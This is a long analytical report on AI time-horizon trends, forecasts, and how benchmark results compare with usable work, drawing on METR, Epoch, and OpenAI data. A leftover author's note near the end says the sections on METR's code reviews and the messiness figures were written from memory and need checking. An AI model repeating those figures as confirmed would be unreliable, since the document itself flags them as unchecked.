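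For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves, ranging from a constant rate of progress to a hyperbola, to the early data and used them to predict the scores of models released in the following six months. It then added one more data point, fitted the curves again, and continued this way through the rest of the data. Curves that overfit past scores do badly in this test.

On three of the four measures, including mathematics, fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch also checked that more frequent releases, which can look like faster progress, did not explain the result.

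WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

The acceleration is therefore well supported for mathematics and programming, but Epoch warns that it may not extend to work that is hard to check. The evidence for a single break is weaker, because several curves that speed up gradually predicted almost as well, and developers changed several other things in the same few months, such as how much computing power models use to answer. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which looks more like a gradual change.

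Models crossed most of the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where horizons rise easily, in 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models had much effect. This would have made the earlier growth look too fast, so the flat stretch probably doesn't explain the break, and the true acceleration may be larger than it appears from the horizons.

Reinforcement learning could also produce a temporary burst of progress. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. A developer that uses a small share of its computing for reinforcement learning can increase that share quickly. Once the share is large, the computing used for it can grow only as fast as the developer's total computing. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet, but the period covered by the prediction doesn't end for another year.

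### Faster than exponential

If AI speeds up AI research, each doubling could take less time than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All future doublings would then take a total of 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite in three years. That can't literally happen, but it shows how far accelerating growth eventually diverges from growth with a constant doubling time. The two are hard to tell apart at first, because three doublings would take 9.8 months with acceleration and 10.8 months without it, a difference that measurement noise could easily hide.

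*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, included a curve of this kind for the 80% time horizon. Just after GPT-5 scored 25 minutes, a commenter in the thread started by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, read the curve as predicting four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.6 reached about 1.2 hours in February 2026, and Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes in METR's May results, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026). The curve therefore rose too early, but a slower or later acceleration could still fit these results.

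The best evidence for a recent acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes METR's analysis of AECI, an index of benchmark scores at the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the increase but has no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't fully check this judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

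Cotra argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That is a much stronger claim than that the growth rate doubled once. A single doubling could come from a new training method or more computing power, after which growth would continue at the new rate. To show compounding, METR would need to observe the rate rising again as models improve.

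Time horizon estimates can't yet show whether the doubling time has halved since October 2025. The 2025 doubling time was 135 days, or 4.4 months, so half of that would be 2.2 months. METR's November interval includes both values, though 2.2 months is only just inside it.

### A curve that levels off

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani proposed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth could soon level off. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. A sigmoid rises almost exponentially at first, grows fastest at its inflection point and then flattens. Their fit put that point at 6 June 2025, so the number of hours added each month should already have been falling.

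A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, which for this curve is in early June 2025. On METR's original suite, o3 scored 94 minutes in April and Grok 4 scored 109 minutes in July, so the curve's height in early June is roughly 100 minutes and its ceiling is a little over three hours. Newer models exceeded that ceiling within months. Opus 4.5, which was not in the data, scored 289 minutes on the same suite. Opus 4.6 then scored 12 hours, and even the bottom of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

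The way Ge and colleagues measured fit helps explain the error. They minimised squared errors in minutes, which gives most of the weight to the newest models. Predicting 15 minutes for GPT-4 instead of 5, a threefold error, adds 100 to the total, while missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 17, or 10%, adds 289. The sigmoid had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the time horizons, where equal percentage errors count equally, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable.

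METR gives a more general reason to distrust such fits. The left side of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so when the data come only from that side, tiny differences can change the predicted ceiling enormously.

Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

*h* = γ₁ × *B* × (1 + γ₂ × *R*)

*B* is the ability of the base model and *R* is the contribution of reasoning. Each follows its own sigmoid, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their scale. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered sigmoids can look exponential for a long time, because one technology starts to improve quickly as another levels off, but the product flattens once the last technology levels off. Their fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026.

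There has been no sign of the predicted slowdown since June. METR found that Claude Mythos 5, released that month, solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and judged the advance to be roughly on trend. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November, also points to continued progress. But five months is a short test, and noise could still hide a gradual slowdown that began in June.

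Ge and colleagues say that new breakthroughs could sustain growth, so continued growth would not refute their general idea. Anyone could add a third sigmoid to the equation to represent the next technology. To be testable, the model needs a date by which growth must slow unless someone names the breakthrough that prevented the slowdown. Ge and colleagues present their work as a warning about fragile forecasts rather than as a forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

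### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several people made numerical forecasts that can be checked against later models. The Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) predicted Mythos's horizon from its scores on other benchmarks before METR published a result. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025.

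| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | Many month-long software tasks within five years | METR's trend line passes a working month in mid-2027 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025 | About 1.2 hours in February 2026 |
| ryan_greenblatt, 2025 | Possibly 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 hours (GPT-5, original suite) |
| Superforecasters, early 2026 | 80% horizon of 3 to 4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
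| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by September 2026 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by September 2026 |
| Donahue, April 2026 | 16 hours for Mythos | At or beyond the limit of reliable measurement |

Cotra's January forecast is the most instructive because it included its reasoning and a range. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend, slightly fewer than two doublings a year, implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached roughly the top of that range, with almost four months left in the year.

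Opus 4.6's 12-hour result, which came only weeks after the forecast, had already changed Cotra's mind. In March, Cotra guessed that horizons on tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. That now looks too high, since METR's trend line reaches about 50 hours in December. But two stronger models have come out since GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling from 40 hours would not be surprising.

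Forecasts of a sudden jump in 2025 were too high, and those made at the start of 2026 were too low. One likely reason is that forecasters gave too much weight to the latest few models. *AGI Progress Journal* calculated a doubling time of 45.5 days for the six months before February 2026. At that rate, the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 would have grown to about 300 hours by early September, more than seven times GPT-6 Astra's horizon. The average doubling time of seven months, based on all models since 2019, responds too slowly to changes in the growth rate. A rate fitted to two or three years of models has predicted growth better than either.

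### Mathematics and other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR used existing benchmarks to measure time horizons in other domains and test whether software was a special case. The estimates of how long tasks take humans were rougher than in METR's own suite. Competition mathematics, science questions and programming all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months, so software was not unusual among tasks that require reasoning and have a definite answer.

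Time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were far shorter, but they were growing at a similar rate. A domain with a horizon 64 times shorter and the same doubling time is six doublings behind, which is three and a half years at seven months per doubling and less than two years at 3.6 months. The horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so the software trend can't show when AI will be able to do work in general.

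Evaluators can't extend the comparison with competition mathematics much further, because several models now get full marks at the olympiad and research problems lack measured human times. Epoch's mathematics index avoids this problem by leaving out human time, but its scale therefore doesn't measure hours of work.

Time horizons may grow more slowly on real work than on test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds a large and widening gap.

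## Passing the tests and doing usable work

METR's time horizons come mostly from tasks that a program scores, and work that passes may still not be good enough to use. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes posts on X that use the time-horizon graph to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, which would require AI to produce work that employers accept.

Even when an agent doesn't cheat, its work can pass the tests and still be unusable, because tests check only what their author thought of. A program may give the right output for every test but repeat the same 50 lines in six places, so the next programmer has to make every change to those lines six times.

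### Code that passes its tests

In August 2025, METR published *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, in which an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR ran the tests written by the projects' developers, then reviewed the code by hand to decide whether a maintainer could merge it into the project without further changes. Judging whether work is usable as it stands is called holistic scoring.

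The agent's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR judged none of it ready to merge. Typical faults were missing documentation, too few new tests, and code that broke the project's formatting rules or would be hard to maintain.

METR estimated that the code that passed the tests would need another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task. Such code can still save time. Suppose a task takes a developer 75 minutes, and fixing the agent's passing code takes 25. The developer saves 50 minutes when the code passes, or an average of 19 minutes per task if 38% of attempts pass and the rest are useless. If the developer also spends 15 minutes reading each attempt, the average saving drops to 4 minutes.

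With only 18 tasks, zero acceptances is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 15%. The model also dates from February 2025.

METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, appeared in March 2026. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 repairs by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. They said whether they would merge each repair and gave the main reason for each rejection: it didn't fix the fault, it broke other code, or the code was poor.

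The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI code by 0.68. For example, a model with 34% of its repairs accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. The models' adjusted acceptance rates averaged about 24 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores. The acceptance rates also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the scores, but METR considers that finding only suggestive.

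The adjustment adds some uncertainty, because 47 repairs are too few to estimate the human rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted rate in the example between 42% and 62%. Dividing by the human rate also assumes that maintainers are equally likely to reject good code whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The agents still had one disadvantage in the comparison. The 47 human repairs were final versions, and developers usually revise their code after a maintainer comments on it. The agents got no comments and only one try. METR therefore did not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, but the study does show that a SWE-bench score overstates how often a maintainer could merge an agent's first attempt.

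Neither study covers models from 2026. The closest newer evidence comes from METR's NanoGPT test, where the maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of the improvement from Claude Opus 4.8. This is one person's verdict on one kind of work, so it can't establish how far acceptance rates have risen.

### What makes a task messy

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features of real work that might make tasks harder for AI than their length suggests. These include mistakes that can't be undone, surroundings that change while the agent is working, a need to coordinate with others in real time, and a scoring rule that the instructions don't spell out. They gave each of the longer tasks in their original suite a messiness score equal to the number of these features it had.

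Each extra messy feature lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. An agent with a two-hour time horizon would have about a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task of average messiness, but about a 26% chance on a two-hour task with three more messy features.

METR's tasks were quite clean, with an average messiness score of 3.2 and none above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If the straight-line trend continued that far, the agent's chance of success on a two-hour piece of such work would be near zero. No task in the suite was messy enough to check this, and the effect could well level off. The score also weights every feature equally, although an irreversible mistake may matter far more than an unstated scoring rule.

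Agents did worse on the messier tasks than on the cleaner ones, but they had improved at a similar rate on both. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier tasks had stalled. Their data ended with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before much of the recent progress from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that lack clear, fast feedback. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. An agent can test whether its evaluation runs, but not whether it measures something worth knowing. Its value may become clear only after researchers have used it on several models.

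Coverage of the results has been confusing. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Faisal's article quotes the same rating, but the summary published with it says that no model cleared the bar.

The two findings are consistent if the bar was lower than the standard for actual use. A design might be about as good as METR would expect from a competent applicant and still not be worth adding to METR's own tests. Faisal's statement that none of the evaluations was good enough for METR to use supports this reading. But neither article defines the bar, so the claim that no model cleared it is best ignored, and "borderline" shouldn't be taken to mean that models can now do this job.

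The rating suggests progress, because a year earlier the best models were "clearly below the bar". But METR's workload has changed little, because an evaluation that nobody uses saves no work, even if it nearly meets the standard.

Neither article reports how evaluations designed by people did under the same review. This comparison matters because the SWE-bench maintainers rejected a third of the human code they reviewed. If METR's staff would also find most of their colleagues' first drafts useless, a result of zero would reflect less badly on AI.

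In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's September tests of Claude Opus 5.5 used a similar dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of conceptual arguments that people have rated. Evaluators can compare a model's ratings with the human ones automatically, so testing this kind of judgement takes much less work than testing evaluation design.

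The human baseline here is how well people agree with one another. Suppose each expert's rating is the argument's true quality plus some personal noise, and two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.6. A model that knew the true quality of every argument would then have a correlation of about 0.77 (the square root of 0.6) with a single expert, which is above the human baseline. Disagreement among the raters therefore can't explain why a model scores below people on such a test, because it lowers people's scores too.

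Developers can also train models on ratings. A model could learn to predict them without getting better at spotting bad arguments in its own work, so a future human-level score would be weaker evidence than it sounds.

In June, METR found related weaknesses in Claude Mythos 5 on longer tasks. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions in hard software tasks, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Such mistakes are serious because the agent may do all its later work competently but towards the wrong goal.

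### Costlier tasks of the same length

A lot of work falls between software with automatic tests and philosophy, because its results can be checked but checking them is expensive. One example is training a model to test an idea about training. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents do somewhat worse on more expensive tasks than on cheaper ones that would take a person equally long, but the doubling times were similar for both.

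Expensive feedback probably hurts agents more than people because agents rely heavily on trial and error. An agent that can run its code 200 times an hour doesn't need to be right the first time, but if each run costs $500, it has to work out in advance which experiments are worth running.

As with computer use, a shorter horizon with a similar doubling time means a fixed delay. If the horizon on costlier tasks is half as long, the delay is one doubling time, which would hardly matter for a forecast several years ahead. But costlier tasks can still have a clear result, so this finding doesn't show that work with no agreed measure of success follows the same pattern.

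### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff regularly do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, from October. Six leading models attempted tasks in five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. They had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch checked each result against a rubric listing the points on which it would judge an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely leave the task to AI.

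Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues say that if a person had submitted any of these tasks, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but it produced a chart cluttered with far too much information, while Epoch's designer had made a simple one. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

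Astra's mistake is more serious because a reader would have to check the experiment's settings to learn that the research report's main finding was false, while anyone can see that a chart is cluttered. A rubric score won't reflect this difference unless the rubric gives errors like Astra's a very large weight.

A score of 65% also doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that models may be earning the easier points, as when they suggest promising research directions but can't turn them into workable experiments. Even if all points were equally hard, a model with an independent 65% chance of earning each of ten points would earn all ten only 1.3% of the time. That rises to 11% at 80% per point and to 60% at 95%. Scores can therefore improve for a long time before any task can be handed over to AI, and then several may become ready in quick succession.

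Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch partly automated this step and removed it from the test. Removing solved tasks is sensible for a test of what AI can't yet do, but it hides progress in the average. If a model scores 100% on one task and 65% on each of five others, its average is 71%. Dropping the solved task lowers the average to 65%, although the model is the same.

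The newer models in Hong's November test, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. This is the best current evidence that models with time horizons of many hours still don't produce work that one demanding employer would accept without changes. Epoch is a small research institute, though, and other employers may have lower standards or more routine work.

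The success rate was much lower on the Remote Labor Index, an older test of freelance work cited in a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' post. The index covers 240 paid projects in 23 fields. The best agent automated 2.5% of them, and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. About 46% of the failed projects were finished but below a professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete or had unusable files. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

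### A lasting weakness or a delay?

One explanation for these results is that current training methods don't produce good judgement at any scale. No program can check whether a research question was well chosen, so reinforcement learning has little signal to train on. If so, models would keep improving at work that a program can check, while their judgement stayed below that of a good employee.

The other explanation is that AI's judgement improves at the same pace as its other abilities but started from a lower level. In that case, AI would reach any given standard on open-ended work a fixed time after reaching it on checkable work.

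The evidence fits neither explanation perfectly. Judgement is clearly improving, since evaluation design went from clearly below the bar to borderline in a year. This favours a delay, as do the similar trends on messy and costly tasks. On the other hand, maintainers' acceptance rates seem to have risen more slowly than SWE-bench scores, and Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work inside OpenAI grew between June and October. But Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations from Epoch's capability index, not measured time horizons, so part of that growth may come from the extrapolation.

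Slower improvement is a third possibility, and it fits the evidence at least as well.

[Author's note, to delete once checked: the supplied pages did not cover METR's August 2025 and March 2026 code reviews or the messiness figures, so I wrote those from memory. The costlier-tasks finding comes from the section brief. All of these need checking against the originals.]

The three possibilities imply different gaps. Suppose the time horizon on checkable tasks doubles every 3.6 months, and the horizon on judgement tasks is now a sixteenth as long. In 14.4 months, the horizon on checkable tasks will be 16 times as long as it is now.

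| Judgement tasks | Gap after 14.4 months | Delay after 14.4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Double every 3.6 months (fixed delay) | 16 times | 14.4 months |
| Double every 7.2 months (slower improvement) | 64 times | 21.6 months |
| Don't improve (lasting weakness) | 256 times | 28.8 months |

Evaluators would have to give the same judgement tasks to several generations of models to tell these apart. The same experts should grade old and new work together, with human work mixed in and the names removed, because graders' standards may change from year to year. Two measurements a year apart could separate a 16-fold gap from a 64-fold one if each were off by less than a factor of two. METR has too few judgement tasks for that, and Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

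Some of the tasks should also be new to developers. If models improve only at the kinds of judgement developers have collected expert ratings for, each new kind of work will need its own ratings and have its own delay. If they improve just as fast on tasks nobody has trained them for, a fixed delay becomes much more plausible.

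## Evidence from developers and AI companies at work

Epoch AI's tests use real tasks, but the models do them alone. At work, a person chooses which tasks to give the AI, writes the instructions, waits, checks the result and often repairs it. Studies of workplace use measure how much faster people work with AI, or how often agents finish the tasks people give them.

### The 2025 trial

In July 2025 METR published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial with 16 developers. Each worked on a large open-source project, and on average they had about five years' experience with it. They listed 246 repairs and improvements that the projects needed anyway, averaging about two hours each. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI,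 running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers don't explain the result. It more likely arose because the developers knew far more about their projects than a model could draw on. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they often read code and then discarded it. A newcomer to the same projects might have saved time with AI.

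The slowdown finding is now out of date. The models tested had time horizons of about an hour or less, and METR wrote in early 2026 that newer ones seem to speed developers up materially. The gap between how fast developers felt they worked and how fast they actually worked still matters, because companies often rely on their staff's own estimates.

### Why the repeat was hard to interpret

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Others joined but held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, since METR might have required them to do those tasks without it. In its February update, METR (2026) adds that it paid $50 an hour instead of the original $150, which probably made developers choosier.

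Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer leaves three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial covers seven tasks and the measured saving is only 14%. If the developer leaves out all five, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was larger than its raw data suggested.

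Many developers had also started to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. If a developer works on three two-hour tasks in parallel and finishes them all in three hours, each task takes longer from start to finish, but the developer does six hours' work in half the time.

Agents also change which tasks people attempt. Some developers told METR that they had picked work that suited AI. METR (2026) addressed this directly in a May survey by asking separately about "speed", meaning how much the time taken by tasks differs, and "value", meaning what respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable. If an agent helps someone make an eight-hour chart in one hour, the speed-up is eightfold, but the gain in value may be tiny if nobody would have spent a day on that chart. The answers are still self-reports, so the problem that the 2025 trial exposed remains.

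### A trial in which everyone uses AI

METR's November 2026 pilot avoids most of these difficulties. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them all the same task, speeding up a fine-tuning script. Participants did not have to work without AI and could not choose an easier task. METR counted only active human time, so they could leave an agent running without using up their eight hours.

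People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares two AI models, so it can't be compared directly with the 19% slowdown, which compared AI with no AI. If Opus 4.6 had made people twice as fast on this job as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would have made them about 3.6 times as fast, but the pilot had no group working without AI, so it couldn't test this.

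A speed-up of 1.8 times can also mean only a small difference in the final result. Suppose people with Fable 5 cut the script's running time by 50% after 4.4 hours and by 55% after eight, while those with Opus 4.6 take eight hours to cut it by 50%. The first group reaches the 50% cut 1.8 times as fast but finishes only five percentage points ahead, because late improvements are hard to find.

METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full studies. The job also suits AI unusually well, because an agent can measure every improvement by running the script. The speed-up could be much smaller on research where people have to decide what to measure.

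### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI has data on a much wider range of work, because it can analyse what its researchers ask agents to do. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a report published on 6 September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to examine the researchers' sessions with coding agents and grouped the tasks by the estimated time that a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

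That exclusion could matter a good deal. If 35 of 100 tasks succeed, 41 fail and 24 have no clear outcome, the reported success rate is 46%, but the true rate could be from 35% to 59%.

The September report also counted successes that needed human help. Over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both statements can be true, because a system that can complete a task of a few days with guidance may still fail at most shorter tasks without it.

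On 18 November OpenAI published a second report under the same main title. It uses an updated method to estimate how often agents succeeded without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). METR's agents also work without help, so these figures are better than the first report's for comparison with time horizons.

The table gives OpenAI's estimates, followed by rough time horizons calculated by drawing METR's logistic curve through each month's two success rates. The calculation assumes that tasks take 2.8 hours in one group and 5.7 hours in the other, the geometric midpoints of the groups' ranges.

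| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, compared with METR's estimate of 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly changed, but it is less reliable because it is far shorter than any of the tasks used to calculate it.

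### How delegation affects the success rate

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. This could matter a lot because success rates varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents the 25% figure as a 75% failure rate, which is too harsh because some of the remaining tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in.

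Suppose researchers delegated only these two types of work, and agents never improved at either. If monitoring rose from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47%. OpenAI's September report found a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring between January and August, so part of the improvement since March could come from a shift toward monitoring tasks.

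Changes in what people delegate can also hide progress. The same report says that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks. As agents improve, people may stop giving them easy two-hour jobs one at a time and try harder ones, which would hold the success rate down. Unless OpenAI gives each new model the same sample of tasks, nobody can tell which effect was larger.

Other figures in the November report measure activity or opinion. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. More expensive models account for an unknown part of the increase. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, for each researcher, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day, but rightly notes that running time is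 a poor measure of output quality.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive with agents. A forced choice may produce more careful answers than asking people how much faster they feel, but this one was hypothetical.

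In interviews, the researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas OpenAI asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that agents are starting to contribute ideas as well as labour, although a few remembered examples aren't enough to tell how often this happens.

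Anthropic's best-known figure is its estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That figure is a share of all the work, weighted by human working time and based partly on Claude's own ratings, whereas OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate. An agent given only small jobs could succeed at nearly all of them and still lead very little of the work.

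### Naam's case against the benchmark trend

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, thinks that OpenAI's and Google's figures discredit the forecasts based on METR's graph. In September, he had already questioned whether AI that helps to improve AI would lead to runaway progress, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026).

In a November essay, Naam notes that METR's time horizons describe performance on benchmarks. Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so they tend to leave out the messier parts of real work. OpenAI and Google now have data on real work, and it shows much shorter horizons. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. Naam concludes that the familiar charts badly mislead readers about both what AI can do now and how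 fast it is improving.

Naam expresses the gap as a ratio between a benchmark-based 80% horizon and the horizon inside each company. Google's data come from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its tests.

| Benchmark-based figure | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated METR horizon, matched by model | 33 | 41 |
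| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimated METR horizon of the leading models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The last row implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's figure is close to the 16 minutes calculated above from its two published success rates, so Naam's reading of the internal data looks reasonable. Google's similar result makes it less likely that the whole gap comes from how one company classifies tasks.

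### How much of the gap is real?

Critics have questioned the use of the Epoch Capabilities Index to extrapolate the METR horizons in Naam's table, and the 26.7-hour figure does look too high. On METR's own trend line, even the 50% horizon is only about 25 hours in late August, and the 80% horizon is usually around a fifth as long, or five hours. The ratio of 133 is therefore best ignored, but even without Epoch's index, the METR horizon is still about 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

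Some tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to make an idea work that can't work. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, but nobody does this for a researcher's daily requests.

Impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve where the 80% horizon is normally a fifth of the 50% horizon, this shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of five. The 50% horizon falls by less than half, because the agent needs to complete only 59% of the possible tasks. If 20% or more are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon. Naam's choice of 80% is sensible for judging whether people can rely on an agent, but it makes the comparison with METR's tasks very sensitive to impossible requests.

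METR and OpenAI may also be counting different people's time. METR's task lengths are for newcomers, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. OpenAI's estimates may be closer to the time one of its own researchers would need. If so, a 12-minute job at OpenAI would count as one to three and a half hours on METR's scale, which could account for most of a 25-fold gap. The true ratio is uncertain because OpenAI estimated its times and METR's longest tasks also rely on estimates.

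The comparison is more robust at a 50% success rate. METR estimates GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about 40 hours, roughly 18 times the 2.2 hours for OpenAI's agents in October. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks are impossible, the agents' horizon on the rest would be about four hours. If a newcomer would also need three extra hours to learn the code, that horizon would be about seven hours on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink to about sixfold. These adjustments are guesses, but they suggest that differences in measurement explain a large part of the gap, though not all of it.

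Naam's critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead wouldn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare estimates for matching models, but it could mean that agents do better on real work at Anthropic. Naam objects that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and calls on it to do so. Outsiders can't settle the question from METR's assessment either, because of Anthropic's redactions.

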